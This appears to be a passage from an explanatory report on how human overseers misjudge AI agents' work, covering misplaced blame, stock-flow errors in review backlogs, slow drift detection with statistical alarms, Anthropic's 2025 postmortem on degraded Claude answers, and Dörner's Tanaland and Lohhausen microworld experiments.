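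Twenty-six people playing six games yield at most 130 pairs of consecutive games, and pairs from the same player are not independent. This sample can support the claim that these players revised the timing of attacks more after losses than after wins, but we can't use it to determine how common misplaced blame is or whether it would persist after weeks of practice. The players also made every decision themselves with AI advice, so the experiment did not test people overseeing agents that act on their own.

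### A bad result from last month

Suppose the shop now uses two agents, one that screens claims for fraud and one that pays them. In early February, the warehouse reports unusually many empty parcels from claims that the agents settled in mid-January. Since mid-January, the manager has lowered the payment limit, the supplier has updated the screening model, and the Christmas returns have ended. Any of these changes may already have solved the problem or made it worse, but the report covers only claims settled before them.

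If the overseer behaves like the players in the naval game, she will adjust whatever seems most closely connected with the loss, probably the payment agent, because it sent the money. She will do this even if the screening agent passed the false claims. The mistake could be hard to discover, because stricter payment rules will reduce losses somewhat whichever agent was at fault, and an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a better one anyway. She may then conclude that she found the cause, while the screening agent continues to let false claims through. This is an analogy, since none of these experiments followed an overseer through such a case, but the case requires nothing more unusual than a late report and two possible causes.

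AI agents, unlike forest fires, can record everything they do. With a complete log, the manager could trace an empty parcel back to the claim, the screening verdict, the payment and the version of each model involved. This would answer many questions of blame, for example by showing that the payment agent had paid a claim that the screening agent had marked as suspicious.

A log could even stop the swings in the earlier example. In week 2, the manager's report shows an error of 100 euros, but her log shows that she has since made two corrections of 50. If she subtracts them, she gets zero and leaves the rules alone. This works in the example because she knows exactly what each correction does and nothing else is changing. A display could do the subtraction for her.

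However, people don't reliably use records this way. Sterman's participants could see the value of every variable and a graph of the whole game so far, with no time limit, and most still produced large swings. Paich and Sterman told their participants to keep a log. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) compared two ways of presenting feedback and recorded participants' reasons for their decisions. The participants knew what made the task complex but couldn't deal with that complexity effectively in either format. These were all microworld experiments, and an overseer with a searchable log and an AI model to read it might do better.

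A harder problem is that assigning blame requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which a log doesn't record. Parakh and Feigh recorded every recommendation and decision in their game but still could not say with certainty which decisions were errors. They judged players against a sequence of moves the AI had made without a human. Once a player departed from that sequence, the battle and the advice changed, so some players never faced the decisions used to judge them. The refund manager has the same problem. She can run January's claims through the old and new screening models and compare the verdicts to see whether the update mattered for those claims. But different verdicts would have led customers to make different claims in the following weeks, and her log contains only the claims they actually made.

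## Accumulation and the misjudgment of stocks and flows

People misjudge changing systems even without feedback delay. Many well-educated people go wrong on a system with just one quantity, one inflow and one outflow, even when they can see the whole record of both flows on a single page.

The quantity is a stock, like the unsettled claims in the refund operation. Counted in days, it changes with its inflow and outflow according to this rule:

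stock today = stock yesterday + today's inflow − today's outflow

For flows that vary continuously, the same relationship is dS/dt = I − O, or equivalently S(T) = S(0) + ∫ (I − O) dt, integrated from time 0 to T. The difference I − O is the net flow. A stock therefore rises whenever its inflow exceeds its outflow, even if the inflow is falling. Many people who have studied calculus fail to apply this rule, even though it doesn't require calculus.

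### The department store task

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2008), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman asked 173 graduate students in a course at MIT's business school four questions about a graph. Its two lines showed how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. All the students had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

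| Question | Right answer | How to find it | Students who got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | Minute 4 | Highest point of the "entering" line | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | Minute 21 | Highest point of the "leaving" line | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | Minute 13 | Where the two lines cross | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | Minute 30 | Compare the gaps between the lines before and after they cross | 31% |

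The first two questions are about the flows and test whether someone can read the graph. The other two are about the stock, the number of people in the store. More people enter than leave until minute 13, so the store keeps filling. After that the flows reverse in size and the store starts to empty, so it must have been fullest at minute 13, when the lines crossed.

The store was therefore emptiest either at the start or at the end. The gap between the lines has twice the area after minute 13 as before it, so the store lost twice as many people as it had gained and ended with fewer than it started with. The areas are easy to compare by eye. When Cronin and colleagues asked 12 members of the school's support staff which was larger, all of them chose correctly.

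Many students mistakenly chose the moments when the store was filling or emptying fastest. On the third question, 29% chose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, and on the fourth, 30% chose minute 17, when departures exceeded arrivals by the most. But the store kept filling for another five minutes after minute 8.

Cronin and colleagues call the general error stock-flow failure, and they attribute much of it to a correlation heuristic, the belief that a stock moves as its flows do. The belief is harmless when the net flow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too, but it misleads in most other cases. For example, a government that reduces its deficit is still adding to its debt, which will shrink only if the government runs a surplus.

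### What the follow-up experiments ruled out

To test whether the graph or its 60 data points had caused the students trouble, Cronin and colleagues shortened the record to 12 minutes and gave it to 271 students in a later year of the same course, as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a written description. Scores on the two stock questions were 52% and 41% with the line graph, 54% and 45% with the table, and 47% and 42% with the text. None of these differed reliably from the first experiment or from the others. Scores were highest with the bar graph, at 69% and 55%, but its lead over the line graph on the third question fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The format may matter somewhat, but even with the bar graph, nearly a third of the students could not say when the store was fullest.

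A less artificial setting did not help either. For some of the 47 undergraduates in the next experiment, the same graph showed water running into and out of a bathtub, and for others it showed the speeds of two cars, with the distance between them as the stock. Across all versions, 28% answered one stock question correctly and 26% the other. But each version had only 13 to 18 participants, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect of context.

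Low motivation is another possible explanation, since nothing depended on the answers. Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates that they could leave as soon as all four answers were right, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16% got one stock question right and 13% got the other, no better than a group without this incentive. After each attempt they learned which answers were wrong. By the sixth, more than 80% had each stock question right, although some may have found the answer by ruling out minutes they had already tried, and the rest were still wrong when the hour ended.

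In the simplest and most revealing test, ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave, and participants write down how many are inside in each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got it wrong, most of them by writing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. In a slightly harder problem, none of those 18 could then say when the store was fullest, while about half of the students who had added correctly could. Cronin and colleagues conclude that many people lack the principle of accumulation rather than merely forget to apply it.

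Finally, 282 graduate students drew the number of people in the store over time, each from one of eight pairs of flows. Only 54% drew the right general shape, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. With constant flows, 83% of the students were right, but with an S-shaped inflow only 19% were. This is the best evidence for the correlation heuristic, because drawing a whole curve reveals more about someone's reasoning than picking a single minute does.

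### Wording, practice and experience

These experiments provide strong evidence that the error is common, but weaker evidence about its cause. Some people may have correctly answered a different question from the one they were given. Someone who writes 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 may have read "how many people are in the store each minute" as asking how many each minute adds. In the original task, 17% and 25% of the students said that the answers to the stock questions could not be determined. The graph doesn't show how many people were in the store at the start, so nobody can calculate how many were there at minute 13. The students only had to say when the number peaked, but a hurried reader could confuse the two questions. But wording can't explain why so many others chose minutes 8 and 17.

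Fischer, Degen and Funke have argued that verbal formats can improve reasoning about stocks and flows. The written version in Cronin and colleagues' experiment did not help, but it only listed the numbers minute by minute. A text that describes how the flows relate to each other could work better.

People also improve when they compare similar problems. Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, had 63 people work through two practice problems, one about a bank account and one about a water tank, with instructions that explained the rules of accumulation step by step. Participants wrote down what the two problems had in common and then did the department store task. Among those whose practice stocks rose and fell in the same pattern as the number of people in the store, 65.6% correctly identified when the store was fullest, compared with about 42% of those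 whose practice stocks followed a different pattern.

This suggests that people can learn to recognize the structure of a problem in about 20 minutes. But the groups were small, and the benefit also depended on whether the practice graphs looked like the store's. Although the instructions contained everything needed, only 62% of the participants drew the stock correctly in at least one practice problem, and most of the wrong drawings again copied the flows. Gonzalez and Wong suspect that school mathematics is partly responsible, because it trains children to expect one quantity to change in proportion to another. If they are right, people need to unlearn this expectation as well as learn how stocks accumulate.

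It matters more to an overseer whether knowing the operation protects against the error. *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure* (Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter, 2010) compared 180 medical students with 180 undergraduates from another school. Each participant saw the department store graph under one of six labels. Four were medical, such as intravenous fluid and urine, and two were general (body weight and people in a store).

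Overall, 29% of medical students identified when the stock was highest, compared with 13% of undergraduates, and 23% identified when it was lowest, compared with 14%. However, most of this advantage came from the general problems. On the fluid problem, 33% of medical students found the maximum, compared with 3% of undergraduates. They did no better than undergraduates on bone tissue, blood glucose or body temperature. Students with more years of medical school did no better than those with fewer.

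This counts against the idea that familiarity with a subject is enough, but it is weak evidence about real experts. The medical students averaged only a year and a half of training, and they took the test online while the undergraduates took it on paper. Some of the problems may also have been badly chosen. Insulin makes the body's cells take up glucose, but it is not a flow of glucose, so a student who knew the physiology had reason to hesitate over that graph. Brunstein and colleagues call for tests with people who have a wider range of medical experience.

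### A backlog that grows while proposals fall

Suppose AI agents propose 100 changes to a company's software every day, and the staff can review 80. The backlog of unreviewed changes starts at zero and grows by 20 a day. After ten days the manager restricts what the agents may work on, and proposals fall to 90 a day. She later tightens the restrictions twice.

| Days | Proposed per day | Reviewed per day | Daily change in backlog | Backlog at the end | Wait for a new change |
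|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 80 | +20 | 200 | 2.5 days |
| 11–20 | 90 | 80 | +10 | 300 | 3.75 days |
| 21–30 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 300 | 3.75 days |
| 31–40 | 70 | 80 | −10 | 200 | 2.5 days |

The last column assumes that reviewers take the oldest change first, so the wait is the backlog divided by 80. Proposals fall on day 11, but the backlog grows by half over the next ten days. If the manager uses the correlation heuristic, she will think that it began to shrink when proposals fell. On day 40, after she has cut proposals by 30%, the backlog is only back to where it was when she first intervened. The backlog also delays feedback. A fault that an agent begins to make on day 20 won't reach a reviewer for almost four days, and by then more than 300 further changes may contain it.

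One of the eight graphs in the drawing experiment closely matches the manager's situation, since arrivals fell steadily but stayed above departures until the end. About 44% of the students who saw it drew the wrong curve, but only a third of those drew the number of people falling. Nearly half of those who got it wrong showed the number rising but drew a straight line where the curve should have flattened. So only about one in seven of the roughly 35 students made the manager's error. That is far fewer than the headline results suggest, although these students had strong technical training and nothing else to attend to.

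Unlike the students, who had to infer the stock from its flows, the manager can have the software count the unreviewed changes and display the total. She would then notice within a day or two that the backlog was still growing. Such a counter takes almost no effort to add and would remove the simplest form of the error. She would still need to reason about accumulation when planning, for example to see that cutting proposals to 85 won't clear the backlog however long she waits.

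A counter helps only with stocks that someone has thought to count. The reviewers could also get through 100 changes a day by reading less carefully. The backlog would stop growing, but the software would start to accumulate a different stock of changes, those that nobody has properly read.

### Three times the changes, half as many more reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something like this at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new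 pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

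He and colleagues do not report the backlog, the number of pull requests open at any time, but they do report how long pull requests took. In 2025, the time within which 90% were finished rose to a peak of about 66 hours. The average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. Because both volume and waiting times rose, the backlog very probably grew that year.

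It stopped growing. The 90th percentile fell again in early 2026, and most of the added pull requests were eventually merged. But the company achieved this by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Among pull requests with at least one human comment, the 90th percentile was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before volume increased.

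The clearest case of accumulation is therefore code that no person reviewed. The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while total volume tripled, so the company was producing roughly nine times as many unreviewed pull requests each month as before. The stock of unreviewed code has hardly any outflow, because merged code stays in the program until someone rewrites or removes it, and people seldom go back to review what is already running.

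It is less clear whether this stock is harmful. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature from the same author. The AI reviewers may have caught much of what people would have caught. He and colleagues regard these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such short-term measures miss maintenance problems, which one would expect to build up slowly.

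We also cannot tell whether anyone misjudged the queue, because the study did not measure what managers or reviewers believed about it. The move to automated review suggests that somebody had noticed the pressure. But the company's target was a flow, the number of merged pull requests, and a manager who followed only that number would have seen steady progress and no sign that people were reviewing less of the code. That manager would have failed to measure the stock, which is different from seeing both flows and drawing the wrong conclusion.

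### Complexity that outlasts the burst of code

An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), has better evidence of a stock that stayed high after its inflow had dropped. It examined 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, and estimated how each adopter would have developed without it.

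In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to understand, also rose, and it was still elevated six months after adoption. The average increase in complexity was about 42% in the paper's main results but 25% in its discussion. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by about 30%.

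New code is an inflow to a project's complexity, and simplifying or deleting code is the outflow. The burst of new code ended, but the developers did not remove the complexity it had added, so the total stayed high. Part of the increase reflects larger programs, but when He and colleagues allowed for size and for how fast each project was developing, complexity was still about 9% higher among adopters. It is also uncertain how well a score designed for human-written code applies to code written by AI. The tools studied date from 2024 and early 2025, and the projects were run by volunteers and may have had no regular review.

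The stock also appears to have reduced its own inflow. In He and colleagues' statistical models, projects whose complexity had risen went on to add less code, which would make the early gain partly self-defeating. The researchers don't think this effect was large enough to explain the whole slowdown, and suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

A team in this position would find its code's complexity harder to monitor than a review backlog. Developers see new code arrive every day, but they see a program's total complexity only if they run a tool that calculates it. A project leader who used the correlation heuristic might assume that the problem ended when the burst of AI-written code did. In their study, He and colleagues used the projects' public records and did not ask developers what they believed, so we don't know how many made this assumption.

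## Slow drift in monitored data

A team can check the right quantity every week and still miss its slow drift, because no single observation looks abnormal. In the refund operation, suppose the agent initially pays an average of 28 euros per claim, and the weekly average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 euro. The agent treats its notes on past cases as precedents, so each generous payment makes the next one slightly more likely, and the average rises by 10 cents a week. After 30 weeks the agent is paying 3 euros too much per claim, or 3,000 euros a week if it settles 1,000 claims, although no report looked much different from the one before.

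### Drift, jumps, noise and accumulation

If the supplier replaced the model overnight and the average rose by 3 euros at once, that would be an abrupt shift. The manager could see when it happened and look for what had changed that week, whereas with a drift she would have no such date to start from.

Noise is random movement around an unchanged level. In any one week, it moves the refund average about ten times as far as the drift does. But over months the noise largely cancels out, while the drift accumulates.

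Drift is also easy to confuse with accumulation. A backlog can grow while its inflow and outflow stay constant, but in the refund operation the rate of overpayment itself changes. Drift and accumulation often occur together, as they do here, because each week's overpayment adds to the shop's total loss. With 1,000 claims a week, the loss reaches 12,000 euros by week 15 and 46,500 euros by week 30.

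### How well people detect changes in noisy records

In *Change detection under autocorrelation*, Speekenbrink, Twyman and Harvey (2012) gave 50 people the role of trainee flood engineers. Each participant looked at 60 graphs, each showing 50 hours of water levels, and judged whether the level had risen permanently. Half of the graphs contained such a rise, and it was large, averaging about three and a half times the standard deviation of the noise.

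When each hour's noise was independent of the last, participants detected 72% of the rises and reported a rise in 6% of the graphs without one. The researchers also varied the autocorrelation, which is the tendency of each value to stay close to the one before. Refund data are probably autocorrelated, because a bad batch of goods can keep claims high for several weeks. With strong autocorrelation, participants detected 77% of the rises, but false alarms increased to 24%. A chance rise that lasts a few hours looks like a lasting change. A second experiment, with 70 students, gave similar results.

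These figures don't show that people generally overlook change. When the data became harder to read, participants reported more changes. Speekenbrink and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people missed only about 10% of changes but typically raised false alarms in over 40% of the series with no change. Some of the difficulty lies in the data. A statistical model that allowed for autocorrelation detected 92% of the rises in the two experiments, but it also raised false alarms in 16% of the graphs with no rise.

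The task was easier than the refund manager's in several ways. The rises were sudden, participants saw the whole record at once, and they knew that half of the graphs contained a rise. Real problems are usually rarer. If only two of every 100 monitored series had changed, someone with the error rates participants had when autocorrelation was strong would report about 25 changes, one or two of them real. People might become more cautious once they noticed this, but they would then miss more real changes.

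Steyvers and Brown, in *Prediction and Change Detection*, found both errors when people saw values one at a time. Nine observers, including the two researchers, made 1,500 successive predictions of which button on a grid would light up next. The pattern changed suddenly at random moments, on average every ten trials. Some observers mistook chance variation for a change, while others missed small changes. Those in between predicted best. An overseer therefore can't solve the problem just by trying to be more alert.

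Steyvers and Brown also simulated an ideal observer that remembered only the last ten positions, and it did almost as well as one that remembered all of them. Such a short memory would make slow drift much harder to detect, because the refund average rises by 1 euro over ten weeks, which is no more than it fluctuates in an ordinary week.

People who forecast a rising series usually make it too flat, which would lead an overseer to underestimate where a drift is heading. But the psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers found that people make very shallow trends too steep, so the tendency to flatten trends doesn't necessarily make a slow drift look harmless.

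### Gradual change in pictures, climate records and jars of coins

A sudden change in a picture normally attracts attention because it causes a flicker. People often miss even large changes when a brief blank screen hides the flicker. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) found that observers also often missed changes that occurred without any interruption but too gradually to produce a flicker. These experiments are only an analogy for reading weekly reports, because the pictures changed within seconds and a manager who compares two numbers doesn't rely on a flicker.

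The way a slow trend is displayed can make it more noticeable. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), some participants saw a graph of a town's temperatures, and others saw a yes-or-no record of whether its lake had frozen. The trend was equally strong in both. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the study, compared with people who saw the temperature graph, those who saw the lake record thought that climate change had affected the town more and even that the temperature had changed more. A follow-up experiment suggested that this happens because yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden change even when the underlying shift is gradual.

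The refund manager could apply this idea by marking in red every week with an average above 29 euros. At first about one week in six would be red, and by week 20 about five in six would be. But the climate researchers measured how serious a trend seemed to people, not whether they could tell a real trend from a false one. A display that makes change look more dramatic may also cause more false alarms, and a red mark doesn't show how large the overpayment is.

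The experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) is much closer to an overseer's job, but its result is no longer reliable. The 76 participants saw photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. For half of them, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. For the others, the estimates stayed near $10 and then jumped to $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates from then on. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for the group that had seen the jump.

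Even if the result is taken at face value, some participants may have noticed the inflation and approved the estimates anyway. Participants received 4% of any estimate they approved, and they faced a one-in-ten chance of a check that would cost them 5 dollars if the estimate was badly wrong. Approving a 14-dollar estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents.

The more serious problem is that the effect did not replicate. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's co-authors record where the data for their joint papers came from. Bazerman wrote there in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies, which did not confirm the original result. He also wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims and had never had access to the raw data. The experiment should not count as evidence that overseers accept gradual deterioration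 more readily than a sudden change, although one failed replication doesn't rule this out.

*The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes other experiments that found a similar pattern in cheating. People cheated at double the rate when their opportunities to cheat grew gradually. But they were giving in to temptation themselves, so the results are little evidence of whether they would notice someone else's decline.

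### Why a drift can escape notice

An overseer may compare each observation only with the last one. In the refund operation, even a careful overseer would not detect the drift this way, because it adds only 10 cents to the difference between successive weeks, while chance alone typically makes them differ by more than a euro.

The water-level experiments suggest that a complete graph largely prevents this mistake. Speekenbrink and colleagues tested whether participants looked for the largest jump between neighboring points, but this rule best described none of the 120. Most seemed to compare the apparent change with the variation in the whole record. A manager who receives a single number every Monday can't make that comparison without looking up the old reports.

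Someone who remembers the past may still have a baseline that moves. Suppose the manager treats the average of the previous four weeks as normal. The current payment is then always 25 cents above normal, because the baseline rises along with the payments. Gino and Bazerman explained their result in a similar way, proposing that people use past actions as a benchmark, so once they have accepted a slightly inflated estimate, the next one looks acceptable too. The idea is plausible, but the evidence they offered no longer supports it.

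Updating a baseline is often sensible. If the shop's goods become more expensive, the average refund should rise, and a manager who kept last year's baseline would worry every week for no reason. But the payments alone don't show whether higher prices or a more lenient agent caused the increase. The manager could find out by having the agent judge the same hundred old claims every month. Those claims don't change, so a steady rise in the number approved would have to come from the agent.

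The overseer's attention may also fade, as it seems to have among Anthropic's testers and the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*. Neither study involved a fault that grew over time, but fading attention would be especially harmful with one. The manager would read the reports most carefully in the early weeks, when there is almost nothing to find, and would be skimming them by the time the overpayment is large.

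### Two statistical alarms

Statistical alarms aren't affected by fatigue, and they can keep the baseline fixed. The simplest is a three-sigma limit, which raises an alarm when a single observation is three or more standard deviations (sigma) from its target. For the refund agent, with a target of 28 euros, the upper limit is 31 euros. If nothing is wrong and the noise follows the usual bell curve, the weekly average exceeds this limit by chance only about once in 740 weeks.

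This limit treats every week separately. A cumulative sum chart instead adds up small excesses from week to week. If z is the number of standard deviations by which this week's average exceeds the target, the rule for detecting an increase is:

new sum = old sum + z − 0.5, or zero if the result is negative

The 0.5 is the allowance, which keeps small chance excesses from building up. The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, here 5. With these common settings, false alarms are about as rare as with the three-sigma limit.

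The table shows the drift of 10 cents a week with the noise set to zero. One euro is one standard deviation, so the figures can be read as euros or as standard deviations.

| Week | Above the target | Above the previous week | Above the average of the previous four weeks | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
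| 15 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 5.5 (alarm) |
| 30 | 3.00 (alarm) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 32.5 |

The cumulative sum stays at zero for five weeks because the excess is no larger than the allowance. It then grows faster and faster and passes the threshold in week 15. The three-sigma limit triggers an alarm in week 30, by which time the shop has lost another 34,500 euros. The columns for the previous week and the previous four weeks never change, so an alarm based on either would never go off.

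Leaving out the noise exaggerates the difference between the two alarms. A chance rise on top of the drift can cross the three-sigma limit early. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from week to week, the three-sigma alarm has a slightly better than even chance of going off by week 19. The cumulative sum still tends to be faster, but by much less than 15 weeks.

Autocorrelation can mislead both alarms, as it did the trainee flood engineers, because a chance rise that lasts several weeks looks like a real change. To correct for this, statisticians can predict each value from the previous one and chart only the prediction errors. But the prediction, like the moving baseline, soon adapts to a new level, so the alarm is much more likely to catch a shift in the first week than later.

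An alarm also covers only the variable someone chose to monitor. Suppose the agent gradually pays more false claims and refuses more honest ones. The average payment may not change, and a cumulative sum of its deviations from the expected value would then stay near zero for years. To catch this drift, the manager would have to chart something else, such as the share of refused customers who win an appeal, and think of it before the problem appeared.

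Charting everything is also an incomplete answer, because more charts produce more false alarms. If each chart gives a false alarm once in 740 weeks, the manager would get one about every seven weeks with 100 independent charts. With 1,000, she would get more than one a week and might learn to ignore them.

### Four weeks of degraded answers from Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the company's systems made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The overseers were professional engineers with tests, performance data and millions of users, but they still took weeks to find the cause.

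The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's software mistakenly started sending some ordinary requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that the company was preparing for very long inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing that unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests.

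Two more faults appeared during those weeks. On August 25 a wrong setting caused some answers to contain stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply. On August 25 and 26 Anthropic released new code for choosing the next word, which exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this error, but the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Bainbridge had warned that controllers in industrial plants can hide faults in much the same way.

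The first fault was so small at the start that the engineers faced much the same problem as with slow drift, a lasting change hidden in ordinary variation. Strictly speaking, this was not slow drift, because each fault began at a definite moment and a second change, rather than small regular steps, increased the share of misdirected requests.

Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. A rough calculation shows how noise could hide the first fault. Anthropic does not report how much worse the answers to misdirected requests were. If the share of good answers to those requests fell from 90% to 60%, and 0.8% of all requests were affected, the overall share would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Chance alone typically moves the score on a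 1,000-question test by about one point. At the peak, when 16% of requests were affected, the overall share would fall by almost five points, which such a test should detect if it ran on the affected servers.

User reports did not reveal the cause any sooner. In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in complaints. Later reports contradicted one another because each fault produced different symptoms on different systems. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected the rise with that day's change, which seemed routine.

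Averages also made the problem look smaller than it was for many users. On September 9, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a company notice that referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was accurate for most of the period, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that time had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic started releasing a fix for the misdirected requests on September 4, a month after the fault began. It was still adding to its list of affected models on September 12, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

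A cumulative sum of user complaints might have helped in August, since it is designed to detect small, persistent increases. Without the daily numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have raised an alarm before August 29. Counting the ordinary requests that reached the long-input servers would have worked much better. That count should have been close to zero, so a simple fixed limit would have caught even 0.8% on the first day. But someone would have had to suspect that particular mistake in advance.

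Anthropic's remedies address both difficulties. The company has developed more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve its users, where they could expose faults nobody has thought of. It has also added a test for unexpected characters, which will mainly catch a fault it already knows about. It still asks users to report specific changes they notice, because such reports helped its engineers isolate the faults.

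## Side effects and the errors of players in Tanaland and Lohhausen

An overseer can watch one quantity carefully and still do damage elsewhere, as the refund manager might if her demand for photographs drove honest customers away. Dietrich Dörner's large microworlds had many such side effects. Dörner (1990) points out in *The logic of failure* that people can form hypotheses about an uncertain situation and take precautions. He wanted to know how well they do this when almost every measure they take changes something they weren't thinking about.

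### A region and a town to govern

Tanaland was an imaginary developing region whose people lived by farming and herding. Twelve players each governed it as dictator for ten simulated years. They could irrigate fields, buy fertilizer and tractors, improve medical care, regulate hunting or introduce birth control. Each player had six sessions to gather information and make decisions. According to Dörner's book on these experiments (English edition 1996), conditions usually improved at first, most players thought they had solved the region's problems, and then a famine took them by surprise.

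In Lohhausen, 48 players each served as mayor of a small Central European town, also for ten simulated years, spread over eight sessions. Dörner's (1983) lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* describes how such a game worked. The mayor first heard a long list of problems, some serious and some trivial, such as youth unemployment, poor transport links and a swimming pool that needed new tiles. Players asked whatever questions they liked, thought aloud about the answers and announced their decisions, which were not limited to a menu of options. The experimenters entered these decisions into the computer. The researchers taped the sessions and tracked the town's capital, production, unemployment, housing shortage and residents' satisfaction.

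### From more food to famine

The famine in Tanaland began with measures that succeeded in giving people more food and better medical care. Fewer people died, so the population grew. It grew by a percentage of its own size, whereas the food supply grew only by what each new project added.

An invented example shows how long such a policy can look successful. Suppose the region has 1,000 inhabitants and food for 1,100. Every year the player's irrigation works produce food for another 80 people, and the population grows by 8%. After one year the region can still feed 100 more people than it has. This margin falls to 94 after two years and 60 after four, even though each harvest is larger than the last. After six years the region can feed 1,580 people but has 1,587, and after eight it lacks food for 111. The population will grow by another 148 in the following year, so the player would have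 to add food almost twice as fast as before just to keep the shortage from getting worse.

The player meant to help the inhabitants but did not consider how many of them there would be. Considering this in the first year could have led to a policy that combined clinics with birth control. By the sixth year, more irrigation still looked like the obvious answer because it had worked for so long.

Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, describe a similar chain of events in MORO, a later microworld about a group of roughly 500 semi-nomads in the Sahel. The instructions mentioned a lack of water and a growing number of tsetse flies, which endanger cattle. Without discussing goals or strategy, one team had deep wells drilled and hired a company to spray insecticide. Both measures worked as the team intended. The herd grew, ate all the grass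 and destroyed the vegetation, which could not recover.

Water and disease had previously kept the herd small. Once the team had removed both limits, the herd grew until the grass ran out. Dörner and Güss don't report whether the people, who lived mainly on cattle and millet, then starved. Heavy use of the wells can also lower the groundwater until the wells fail.

Another MORO team caused a shortage of cattle. The Moros slaughtered 150 cows a year, and the team assumed that the herd grew by 25% a year, so it calculated that 1,000 cows would produce 250 calves and be more than enough. It sold the rest and at first earned a great deal. The arithmetic was right, but the team had treated the rates of growth and slaughter as fixed, and both were changing. Young cows have no calves for some time, disease kills some of the herd, and a growing population eats more beef. The herd shrank steeply,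 and the team had to spend heavily to build it back up to the 2,800 or so that the Moros needed.

### Good and poor players

Dörner compared the most and least successful players. The poor players seldom worked out what they wanted. Political goals often start as comparatives, such as a "more livable" suburb, which Dörner takes as a sign that people don't yet know exactly what they want. Poor players left such goals vague and behaved like a repair service, taking up the most conspicuous grievance and dropping it as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. Good players' decisions were much more closely related from one session to the next.

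Good and poor players asked similar questions at the beginning. Later the good players asked fewer but more detailed questions and tended to repeat the answers in their own words. They stayed with a topic longer and returned to it after a digression, while poor players jumped between topics or got absorbed in the details of one. Good players also stopped more often to think about how they were approaching the task.

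The good players made more decisions than the poor ones, and more for each purpose, so they were not simply more cautious. A good mayor facing a housing shortage might start a building program and also arrange its financing, whereas poor players made isolated decisions that didn't support one another.

Poor players were also significantly more likely to attack or to run away from the problem. When a factory's output fell, some accused the workers of sabotage and threatened to execute them, and others ordered mass dismissals. Another player heard of a famine and said that people would have to tighten their belts. Those who ran away got headaches, overslept appointments, debated the purpose of the experiment or delegated whatever they couldn't solve.

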